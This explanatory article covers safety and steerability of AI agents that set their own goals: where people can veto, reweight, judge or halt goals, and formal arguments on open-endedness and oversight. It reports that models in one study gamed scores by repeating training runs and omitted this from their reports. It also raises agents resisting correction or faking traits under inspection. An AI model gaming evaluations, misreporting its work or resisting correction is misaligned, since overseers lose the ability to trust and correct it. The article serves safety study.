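# Safety and human steerability of open-ended agents that set their own goals

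## How an agent that sets its own goals works

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that generates its own goals, pursues them and rewards itself for reaching them. The word combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the term in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for a line of work with roots in developmental robotics, where researchers model how children learn. Children invent their own problems when they play, and these researchers want to build machines that do the same. The larger hope is open-ended learning, in which an agent's behaviour stays new to an observer even as the observer gets better at predicting it.

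In most machine learning, engineers choose the task and how to score it, and this choice is also their main way of controlling the system. An autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, makes much of this choice itself. Its safety therefore depends on whether people can still tell what it is pursuing, redirect it and stop it, even as the range of its goals widens. Steerability is how far a given human intervention moves the agent's goals and behaviour toward what the person wanted.

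Agents that set their own goals already exist, mostly in simulated worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional video games while Google's language model Gemini generates its practice tasks and scores its attempts. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary coding assistant a body on a simulated island and files for keeping notes, but did not assign it a task. One of the resulting agents announced that it would spell its own name in cubes, and then did so. Nobody retrained the model during these runs, so each agent relied on its notes to carry forward what it learned.

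### Goals, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes a state *s* of its environment, takes an action *a*, and reaches a new state *s′*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) assigns a number to that step. The policy, π, is the learned rule that picks the next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less.

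A policy trained on one reward function learns one task. If it has learned only to put a knife in a drawer, it can't slice potatoes, although both tasks begin with picking up the knife. Goal-conditioned learning gives the policy the current goal *g* as a second input alongside the state *s*, so that its action depends on both, written π(*s*, *g*). With the knife in hand, the agent goes to the drawer when given one goal and to the potato when given another, and it uses what it learns about handling the knife for both tasks.

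In their survey, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). Here *z* is a compact representation of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, a target image or an encoded sentence, and *R* is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. This matters for oversight because a goal's wording is only half of the goal. "Put the knife in the drawer" has no fixed meaning for the agent until *R* specifies whether a knife lying on top of the drawer counts.

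### One cycle in a kitchen

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built an agent called LMA3 that lives in a kitchen made entirely of text. It reads descriptions, issues commands such as "open fridge", and gets 25 moves per episode, after which the kitchen returns to its starting arrangement. A language model plays three parts: the goal generator, which proposes goals; the relabeler, which describes afterwards what the agent did; and the reward function, which rules on success. The policy is much cruder. It is a dictionary that holds, for each goal the agent has ever reached, the shortest sequence of commands known to reach it. (Other autotelic agents train a neural network for this part.)

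Suppose the dictionary already contains "pick up the knife" and "open the cutlery drawer", each of which takes one command. At the start of a new episode, the generator receives a prompt with the transcript of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached. It must return a new goal and two to four subgoals from that list. It proposes "tidy the kitchen by putting the knife in the drawer", with picking up the knife and opening the drawer as the subgoals. The agent does not yet have evidence that this plan works.

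The policy runs the two command sequences it knows, which leaves it with a knife in hand and the drawer open. It knows no sequence for what comes next, so it tries random commands, favoring ones it has seldom used. Suppose it takes a yellow potato, slices it, and puts the knife on the counter. The agent keeps the transcript, which lists each command and the kitchen's response under a step number.

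Next the relabeler reads the transcript and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, each with the step at which it happened. The goal of the episode plays no part in this. The list might run: pick up the knife (step 1), open the cutlery drawer (step 2), slice a yellow potato (step 4), put the knife away (step 5). The last item is wrong, and language models do make such mistakes. For that reason the reward function, in a separate call to the model, checks the relabeler's list as well as the original goal and its subgoals. After its verdicts the memory looks like this:

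| Goal label | Verdict | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| tidy the kitchen by putting the knife in the drawer | no | nothing, since no sequence reached it |
| pick up the knife | yes, step 1 | the one-command sequence it already had |
| open the cutlery drawer | yes, step 2 | the old sequence, which is shorter than the new one |
| slice a yellow potato | yes, step 4 | a new entry: commands 1 to 4 |
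| put the knife away | no | nothing |

The new entry contains a useless command, because opening the drawer doesn't help slice the potato. The agent will keep that command until a later episode produces a sliced potato in three commands. More importantly, the generator can now build its next proposal from "slice a yellow potato" but not from putting the knife in the drawer. The agent set out to tidy the kitchen, but without anyone deciding it, the episode has made the agent slightly more likely to propose cooking goals.

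The relabeler has even more influence at the start of training. LMA3 begins with no goals and spends its first episode on random commands. For the next 4,000 episodes, it draws goals at random from those that the relabeler has reported and the reward function has confirmed. LMA3 starts using the generator only after that, so all the early goals come from the relabeler.

LMA3 draws on the goals it has reached without ranking them. Many other agents weight each goal, commonly by learning progress, which is the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at it. One formula in Colas and colleagues' survey values a goal at (1 − success rate) × learning progress. If success at slicing potatoes has risen from 20% to 50%, the value is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Opening the fridge always works and cooking an omelette without eggs never does, so neither shows progress and both score zero. The formula uses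 the size of the change but not its direction, so the agent also returns to skills it has begun to forget.

### Turning a failure into a success at something else

When the agent failed at tidying and the sliced potato was treated as its goal instead, that step was hindsight relabelling. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, but the player can learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

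In this method, the agent first stores each step of the episode with the goal it was pursuing, as (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*, *g*). It then stores the step again with a substitute goal *g′* that the episode did achieve, and recomputes the reward for that goal. The substitution is valid because a goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

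Andrychowicz and colleagues used positions as goals, so the substitute goal can be calculated directly as the position where the puck stopped. A substitute goal written in words can't be calculated this way, because many descriptions can fit the same actions. "Slice a yellow potato", "prepare an ingredient" and "waste food" could all describe the same five commands. The agent will learn a different skill, or at least a different name for it, depending on which description the relabeler writes.

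Omissions in feedback can also introduce errors into the data an agent uses to learn its reward function. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE that receives descriptions of its behaviour from a simulated companion. One memory stores what the agent did, for training the policy, and another pairs the final scene of each episode with sentences, for training the reward function. Every sentence from the companion becomes a positive example for that scene, and every other goal the agent knows becomes a negative one. These negative labels are reliable only if the companion mentions everything that happened. If the agent slices a potato and the companion doesn't mention it, the scene is wrongly labelled as one in which the agent did not slice a potato.

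### Who supplies the goal

An instruction-following agent may contain the same goal-conditioned policy as an agent that sets its own goals, but a person chooses its goals, for example by typing "put the knife in the drawer". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) therefore denies that instruction followers are truly autotelic, however fluent their language. Colas and colleagues call IMAGINE language-conditioned but not language-instructed, because sentences direct its behaviour but the agent picks those sentences itself.

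Sources draw the line between agents that set their own goals and agents that don't in different places. *HERAKLES* (2025) reserves "autotelic" for agents that generate, select and train on their own goals, while Colas and colleagues' survey also includes agents that only select goals from a list written by an engineer. The survey also shows that the same code can fall on either side of the line, depending on what counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a game-playing program, chooses how to mix two kinds of reward at the start of each episode. If the component that makes this choice counts as part of the training apparatus, the agent is an ordinary learner, but if it counts as part of the agent, the agent sets its own goals. For safety, it is therefore more useful to ask which component picks the goals, and who can change that component, than to ask whether the agent is autotelic.

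Some agents combine user requests with goals they set themselves. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built a language-model agent that reads the user's request and then, in a separate step, writes its own task. The agent may adopt the request, refine it or replace it, so the user's instruction is only a suggestion.

### Where a person can act

The cycle offers a person four places to intervene: the list of goals, the weights on them, the check on success, and the execution.

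A person can change the list by adding a goal (goal injection) or forbidding one (a veto). Sigaud and colleagues describe a tutor that proposes goals just beyond what an agent can already do. The agent remembers these goals and later practises them alone. Forbidding a goal is more complicated, because both the generator and the relabeler can add goals to the list. If a person bars the generator from proposing "waste food" but the agent happens to throw an apple in the bin, the relabeler can still describe the event as "waste food", and the agent will store the commands that caused it. To keep the skill out of memory, a veto has to cover both components.

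Reweighting changes how often the agent picks each goal without changing the list of goals. In *SIMA 2*, designers can do this by editing the prompt of the model that sets the tasks, for instance to include the agent's weaknesses. Such influence lasts only as long as the agent retains it. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues clears its short-term memory after each run and keeps only what it chose to write to a file, so it loses a user's advice to try something more novel unless it saves that advice.

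The check on success is the least visible of the four parts, and perhaps the most powerful. *SIMA 2* uses Gemini to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Its designers tuned the written scoring criteria until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples. Changing these criteria changes which behaviour earns reward, even if the stated goals stay the same. In the kitchen, a judge that counted knives left on the counter as put "away" would train the agent to leave them out, and the list of goals wouldn't reveal the problem.

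Execution is the only stage at which a person can affect the current attempt. They can halt it or, more selectively, limit it with a standing constraint. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, which guide an agent to a target, from invariant goals, which it must respect at all times. If putting the knife in the drawer is the transient goal, never carrying it near a child would be an invariant one, and it would apply whatever goal the generator proposed, including goals nobody had foreseen. But invariant goals only rule out behavior and do not direct the agent toward what a person wants. Live supervision also decreases as the agent gains independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes among the user's roles the approver, whom the agent needs only when it is stuck, and the observer, who leaves every decision to the agent. Halting an attempt also does not prevent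 the agent from learning from it, since the relabeler can still use the steps before the interruption unless someone discards the transcript.

### Why words seem to help

All four interventions are easier when a person can read the goals. A goal in the form of a target image or a string of coordinates may be precise, but a person can't skim ten thousand of them for alarming ones. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, argue that language also lets the agent form more abstract goals and recombine old goals into new ones. The same properties help people, who can search a list of sentences, forbid a whole category by naming it, or inject a goal by typing it. Recombination can produce nonsense such as "open the parsley", but a reader will at least recognise it as nonsense.

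However, the policy may never process the sentence as a reader does. In IMAGINE, an encoder turns each goal into 100 numbers, which the policy and the reward function receive. These two components learn how to use the numbers, and nothing in the cycle forces the result to match what a person reading the list would expect. Tests are therefore needed to check whether the agent's behaviour matches the labels, and whether the labels stay in ordinary language once training can change them. It is also unclear whether a language model will propose goals that people would endorse, since Colas and colleagues warn that such models carry falsehoods and harmful biases from their training into any agent that relies on them. Even if the list were fully readable, it would still be unclear how far an edit to it changes what the agent does, how long the change lasts, and whether a capable agent would let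 the edit stand.

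## The argument that open-ended learning is necessary and hard to oversee

If AI that only follows instructions could do everything people want, the simplest precaution would be never to build agents that set their own goals. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that AI cannot surpass people in all areas without open-ended learning. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition of open-endedness in *Position* and argue that it makes systems inherently unpredictable, which limits how far anyone can guarantee their safety. If both arguments hold, the most capable systems will also be the hardest to certify as safe.

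### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, academic papers or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the artifacts up to time *t* and uses them to predict the artifact at some later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. The condition for novelty is:

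∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T′* > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". Suppose the observer stops learning at time *t* and tries to predict some later artifact. However hard that one is to predict, an even harder one will come after it. The condition for learnability is:

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t′* between *t* and *T*: E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

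Here the artifact stays the same and the observer's experience grows. Someone who has watched the system until *t′* predicts the artifact better than someone who stopped watching at *t*.

A television tuned to random static shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The observer first learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. Nobody can guess the next frame, but the static isn't novel, because no frame is harder to predict than any other. Now suppose someone keeps changing the channel, and each channel shows a new, arbitrary kind of pattern. This television is novel because it keeps surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. A goal generator that combined kitchen words at random would resemble the static. "Open the parsley" looks odd the first time, but such combinations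 soon stop being novel.

The observer also chooses the loss, which determines which features of an artifact matter. For example, a student who reads a laboratory's papers will probably try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. Under this definition, a system can therefore be open-ended for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn from the system, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might never be surprised by it.

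Since no one can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The artifacts are versions of AdA saved during training, and a human observer tries to predict what each version can do. New abilities kept appearing for about a month, after which novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and they judge that AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended with ten times the computing power.

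### From superhuman ability to open-endedness

The case for open-endedness can be laid out as follows:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. To do this, it must keep finding solutions that people have not found, so its artifacts are novel to people.
3. For people to benefit from these solutions and manage their risks, they must be able to learn from them.
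4. A superhuman AI that is useful and safe is therefore open-ended for human observers.
5. A model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned the patterns in that data will eventually stop being surprised.
6. Superhuman AI therefore needs a process that creates new artifacts, tests them against evidence and learns from the results.

The second step is plausible only up to a point, because superhuman ability implies at most a long run of novelty, while the definition requires novelty without end. An AI that became better than every doctor, engineer and lawyer and then stopped improving would still be superhuman. It would surprise people for years, but in time they might learn everything they could from it. The third step, learnability, is something people would like superhuman AI to have, but it does not follow from superhuman ability. An AI that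 no one could learn from might still outperform everyone.

A more serious problem is that the observer changes between steps 4 and 5. The first four steps are about people, while the fifth is about an observer who can model the whole training dataset, which no person can do. Hughes and colleagues grant that a language model may look open-ended to people across a broad enough range of subjects, because human memory is limited, but reply that its limits show up in narrower areas such as planning. They also present step 6 as a claim about efficiency, since a fixed dataset sufficient for superhuman AI could exist in principle, but nobody is likely to be able to collect it in advance. This is a reasonable bet about engineering, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in their title, that open-endedness is "essential".

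### Whether discovery requires self-chosen goals

Even if superhuman AI has to keep making discoveries, it wouldn't follow that it has to choose its own goals. The first open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues discuss is AlphaGo, whose one goal, winning at Go, was chosen by people. Its successive policies surprised expert players, who also improved by studying them. Hughes and colleagues discuss agents that set their own goals only as an extension of reinforcement learning, which is one of four overlapping routes to open-ended AI that they sketch.

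Go is a narrow domain, and scientific discovery in general might be different. The mathematical results of 2026 are a better test. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. One of the results was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate well (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Later that month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates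 from 1859.

In each of these cases, people had stated the goal precisely, often long before the model existed. The models did set themselves intermediate goals, since a long proof requires many smaller results, but these were steps toward a goal that someone else had chosen. An autotelic agent can adopt a goal that isn't a step toward anything else. It is harder to tell how closely people guided the work, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs.

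AI has done less well at inventing new ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique did better than Fable 5's, but it achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and much of it seemed to copy earlier work. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper on the human technique also fell short of its results, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

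Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on broader research questions. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model usage, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. They also gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent.

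This contrast is weak evidence that open-ended research needs agents that choose their own goals. The agents in these tests already had considerable freedom over what to try, what to abandon and when to stop, and they used it badly. Nothing suggests that they would have done better if they had also been free to replace the research question, and they might have chosen an easier one.

A better explanation may be how easily a result can be checked. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, while testing a training method requires expensive experiments whose results vary by chance. Both of Owen and Bye's models exploited this variation by repeating almost identical training runs until a useless method looked better. The pattern also appears within AI research, where Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score,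 such as the speed of training a small language model. Even there, researchers have found limits on what repeated attempts achieve. When Epoch AI had models play a card game up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes, the models showed very little sign of learning from earlier games. Prime Intellect, a company that ran similar training-speed experiments, found no fundamentally new method in any of its runs.

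The comparison between mathematics and AI research is also rough, because different models did the work. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, gives other possible reasons why discovery seems faster in some fields. Some problems may suit language models better than others, and companies may keep their advances in AI secret.

Even if self-chosen goals aren't necessary for discovery, companies may still let AI choose more of its goals because doing so is faster. The news site The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in work that its model Claude handles. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports less autonomy at OpenAI, where agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026. More than half of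 the successful tasks there that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The need for new goals may also grow as models work through the problems that people have already posed. People can keep posing new problems, so the case for self-chosen goals then depends on whether people can do this fast enough and how much the extra speed matters.

### What novelty implies about prediction

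Sheth and colleagues argue that the danger comes from open-endedness itself. They start from the novelty condition, under which later artifacts will be harder to predict, whatever an observer knows at time *t*. The observer at time *t* can't tell which later artifacts might be harmless scientific discoveries and which might help someone make a dangerous biological agent. They argue that a system trained on a fixed reward is easier to anticipate because observers can at least expect it to favour behaviour that earns a high reward.

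The novelty condition supports part of this conclusion, but it compares different artifacts while holding the observer's knowledge fixed at time *t*. A real overseer can keep watching, and by the learnability condition, everything they see improves their prediction of any given future artifact. Such an overseer cares most about how well they can predict the next artifact just before it arrives, which the loss ℓ(*T* − 1, *T*) measures. Neither condition determines whether this loss rises or falls over time.

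Three simple loss formulas that satisfy both conditions make this clear. The middle columns show the loss for an observer who stopped learning at time 10, and the last two show it for one who has seen every artifact up to the one being predicted.

| Loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) | Stopped at 10, predicts artifact 20 | Stopped at 10, predicts artifact 100 | Kept learning, predicts artifact 20 | Kept learning, predicts artifact 100 |
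|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *t*/*T* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| *T* − *t* | 10 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| *T*² − *t* | 390 | 9,990 | 381 | 9,901 |

The observer who stopped learning does worse over time in every row. The one who kept learning gets steadily better in the first row, stays level in the second and falls further behind in the third. So the definition alone doesn't determine whether an open-ended system will outpace its overseers. Novelty also need not grow without limit, since in the first row even the observer who stopped learning never has a loss above 1.

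Sheth and colleagues also state their conclusion in terms of probability, saying that there will always be later artifacts to which the observer gives a lower average probability. This doesn't follow in general, because a high average loss can come from rare but severe surprises. Suppose an observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy, a standard loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability, the average loss is 0.69. A second artifact turns out four times in five to be something the observer gave a probability of 0.9, and otherwise something it gave a probability of 0.001. The average loss for the second artifact is higher, at 1.47, but the average probability is also higher, at 0.72. The original conclusion about loss is unaffected.

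### A safety certificate that later fails

To get from unpredictability to danger, Sheth and colleagues add a function *h* that measures the harm an artifact does. The risk *R*ₜ(*T*) is the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time *t* expects from the artifact at time *T*. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if, for some times *t* < *T* < *T′*:

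*R*ₜ(*T*) ≤ ε and *R*ₜ(*T′*) > ε

In the text kitchen from the previous section, suppose an inspector approves the agent after judging that its next goals involve only slicing vegetables. Months later, the agent takes up a goal involving hot oil. The approval was correct for slicing vegetables but didn't cover hot oil, so relying on it now is a mistake.

The definition of open-endedness does not imply that this will happen. Novelty concerns how hard an artifact is to predict, and *h* is a separate assumption. An endless series of ever stronger Go players could be completely novel but harmless, and then the certificate would never fail. Sheth and colleagues accept this for a parallel condition about alignment with human values, which they call "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". Their examples of dangerous discoveries make harm plausible in a broad enough domain, but its likelihood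 depends on what the system can do and where people let it act.

The condition also describes a milder failure than its use in the argument suggests. Both risks carry the same subscript *t*, so the inspector who approves the vegetables would, if asked, already rate the hot oil as too dangerous. The mistake is to extend a verdict on one artifact to another without asking. A real surprise would be a case in which the inspector considers the later artifact safe at time *t* and changes that judgement only after learning more:

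*R*ₜ(*T′*) ≤ ε but *R*ₛ(*T′*) > ε for some later time *s*

This second kind of failure is more worrying, because a more careful inspector with the same knowledge would not have avoided it. Whether it leads to harm depends on whether the inspector learns enough before the artifact appears. In both cases, an approval should expire and someone should have to renew it. Sheth and colleagues similarly recommend oversight that adapts along with the system, which would make little sense if overseers who keep learning were bound to fail.

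### Whether overseers can keep learning

The learnability condition assumes that the observer sees the whole history of artifacts, but outside overseers often don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's staff had seen that evidence, but other readers could not. The evidence an overseer does see may also be misleading. Owen and Bye found that one model's report mentioned its repeated training runs only in passing and another's omitted them, although the transcripts showed that both models knew the repetition would inflate their scores. Anyone who read only the reports would have misjudged what the models could do.

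Time also limits oversight, since a person can't absorb hundreds of mathematical papers in a day. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the proofs, though the race to do so had begun. Overseers who rely on tests face a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is some reason to fear what the third row of the table describes, although measuring what a model can do is not quite the same as predicting what it will do.

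By definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, whose style eventually becomes too unusual for an average Go player to learn from, though an expert still can. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building should help people keep up with it.

As a safety argument, this partly just renames the failure, because the system continues to act after people have lost track of it. It may even remain open-ended for another observer, such as an AI with a better memory. But the definition can be used to measure whether people are keeping up. Researchers could show people histories of different lengths and test whether the longer ones still improve their predictions. If longer histories stopped helping, that would be a reason to pause the system. The test would have to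 score predictions of harm, because a person might learn to predict which skills an agent will gain next without learning what it will do with them. It would also need to be repeated regularly, since each result covers only the artifacts that people have seen so far.

Hughes and colleagues also argue, more optimistically, that people need to understand open-ended systems in order to use them, so keeping the systems understandable makes them both safer and more useful. The proofs of 2026 weaken this claim. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A mathematician can build on the theorem without understanding those lines, as long as the formal statement matches the intended problem. A company could therefore profit from discoveries that no one can follow, and would have less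 reason to keep them understandable.

This works because a person fixed the statement in advance and the proof checker tests exactly that statement. If an agent chose its own goals, people would have to find out what it was trying to do, check whether its test for success matched the wording of its goal, and decide whether they wanted that goal achieved.

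## Early safety proposals and the conflict between control and creativity

Some of the first proposals for controlling open-ended AI came from artificial life, a field that studies evolution and other lifelike processes in simulated worlds. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether designers can constrain an open-ended search enough to make its products safe without losing the creativity that makes it worth running. They made few firm recommendations and mostly described experiments that might help answer the question. Researchers have since run some of these experiments, at least in part.

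### Three layers of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives. The ideal objective is the outcome the designer wants, including the unstated wish that nobody gets hurt. Explicit incentives are the pressures the designer builds into the search algorithm. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also develop their own drives, called agent incentives.

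In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually matches the ideal objective closely. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. A designer hoping for general intelligence might create a world where digital organisms compete to survive and reproduce, since similar conditions once produced human brains, without rewarding intelligence directly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to an economic regulator, who sets rules for companies but doesn't design their products.

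Agent incentives make the designer's influence even less direct. Hunger helped early humans survive, yet in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. A drive that once served the explicit incentive can work against it when the environment changes. Designers can change which agents a search favours by adjusting its incentives, but those agents may have acquired a drive that only happened to earn reward.

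### Dogs, foxes and cane toads

Biology offers evidence both for and against this kind of indirect control. People bred wolves into dogs, and one breeding experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

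A fox breeder can inspect each animal and decide which ones reproduce, but after the toads' release nobody controlled their breeding or could take them back. This difference between the successes and failures suggests that controlling AI also depends on keeping the population contained and having humans do the selection. The evidence is weak, though, because tameness is easy to see, and a breeder would struggle to select for a trait that an animal could fake during inspection.

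Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that it may be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. Evolution favoured reasoning because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people now use it to question their own desires, and they value love, justice and creativity for their own sake. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people went beyond evolution's incentive, and a society that cared only about maximising reproduction would discard most of it as inefficient.

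Ordinary alignment work tries to make an agent's goals match the intended ones. One reason is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can be extremely capable and still pursue any goal, however pointless. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI turns the planet into paperclips even though it understands that the goal is trivial. If the thesis is right, designers have to give a capable agent a good goal, because they can't rely on it to drop a bad one.

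The human example shows that agents can outgrow their incentives, but it is weak evidence that the result would be good for whoever set those incentives. People approve of the outcome by human standards, but contraception is a failure when measured by reproductive success, which is what evolution selects for. The designers of an AI that outgrew its incentives would be in evolution's position. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the prospects for a good outcome depend partly on moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, because if it is correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same values as people. Without that assurance, an agent that can reject a bad goal could also reject a correction.

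### The experiments proposed in 2020

One proposal is to measure how much an outcome depends on the history of a run. Researchers run a search for a fixed time, copy its state, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up alike, their shared history largely determined the outcome, but if they diverge, later events still mattered and a later intervention might have too. Biologists had already done this with frozen samples of bacteria. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) applied the method to evolutionary computing, in which programs mutate and the more successful ones reproduce.

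In one experiment, researchers evolved 1,000 populations of small programs to classify numbers as small, large or neither, and only three populations found a perfect solution. For these three, the researchers restarted evolution 100 times from each generation before the solution. In one population, the chance of eventual success jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, the 39th. The best program's score stayed at 75% throughout that jump, and the solution did not appear until generation 75. An overseer watching the scores would have missed the jump in the chance of success.

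The task was harmless, but the same thing could happen with a dangerous skill. Replays wouldn't provide a warning in time, because they require a run in which the outcome has already appeared, and replaying these three histories took roughly 37,000 extra runs.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest training a controller to set the explicit incentives. The controller receives an exact statement of the ideal objective from the designer, chooses incentives, and learns from how well the resulting agents meet the objective. Real designers can rarely write such a statement, but assuming they can isolates the question of whether someone who knew exactly what they wanted could steer the search.

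Related work has searched for good starting rules without training a controller. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) used CLIP, a model that links images with text, to help score all 262,144 rule sets in a family of simulated worlds that includes Conway's Game of Life. The highest-scoring worlds produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. But the score rewarded open-endedness itself, so the experiment didn't test whether a designer could steer such a world toward a particular result.

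Another proposal addresses results that are too dangerous to try. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible behaviours into niches and keeps the best solution found so far in each. As *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) explains, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly and puts the new version in the niche that matches its behaviour. In the proposed benchmark, the algorithm also receives lists of wanted and forbidden niches. It must choose which stored solutions to build on so that it finds excellent solutions for the wanted niches without ever finding a good one for a forbidden niche.

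The algorithm normally learns which niche a solution belongs to by running it, so it can classify a robot as "crashes into walls" only after the robot has crashed. To avoid this, it has to predict the danger from what it knows about nearby niches, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the meanings of the niches could help. For example, in the text kitchen described earlier, an agent forbidden to start a fire might avoid practising with hot oil. It is unclear whether anyone has run this benchmark.

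People could also do the selecting themselves, as fox breeders do. In Picbreeder, a website launched in the 2000s, visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones should reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which human input made a search for novelty more efficient, and they ask whether it could also make the results safer. Because human attention is limited, they propose training a model of people's preferences to select in their place. Researchers have since used language models to judge which new tasks people would find interesting. A task can be both interesting and dangerous, and Sheth and colleagues warn that the models' judgements may diverge from human values.

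To select well, people need to understand what they are selecting. An open-ended search might invent new kinds of neural network that existing tools can't analyse, and Ecoffet and colleagues compare studying them to reverse-engineering the brain. They propose automating interpretability, the study of how a network produces its behaviour. This has since been partly achieved. Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 work in which a language model explained individual neurons in language models. Explaining an unfamiliar architecture is harder, but open-ended search may sometimes produce networks that are easier to understand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines networks that draw images and reports that open-ended processes often produce "surprisingly elegant representations". It is unclear whether this extends to agents that pursue goals.

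### Oversight that keeps up with the system

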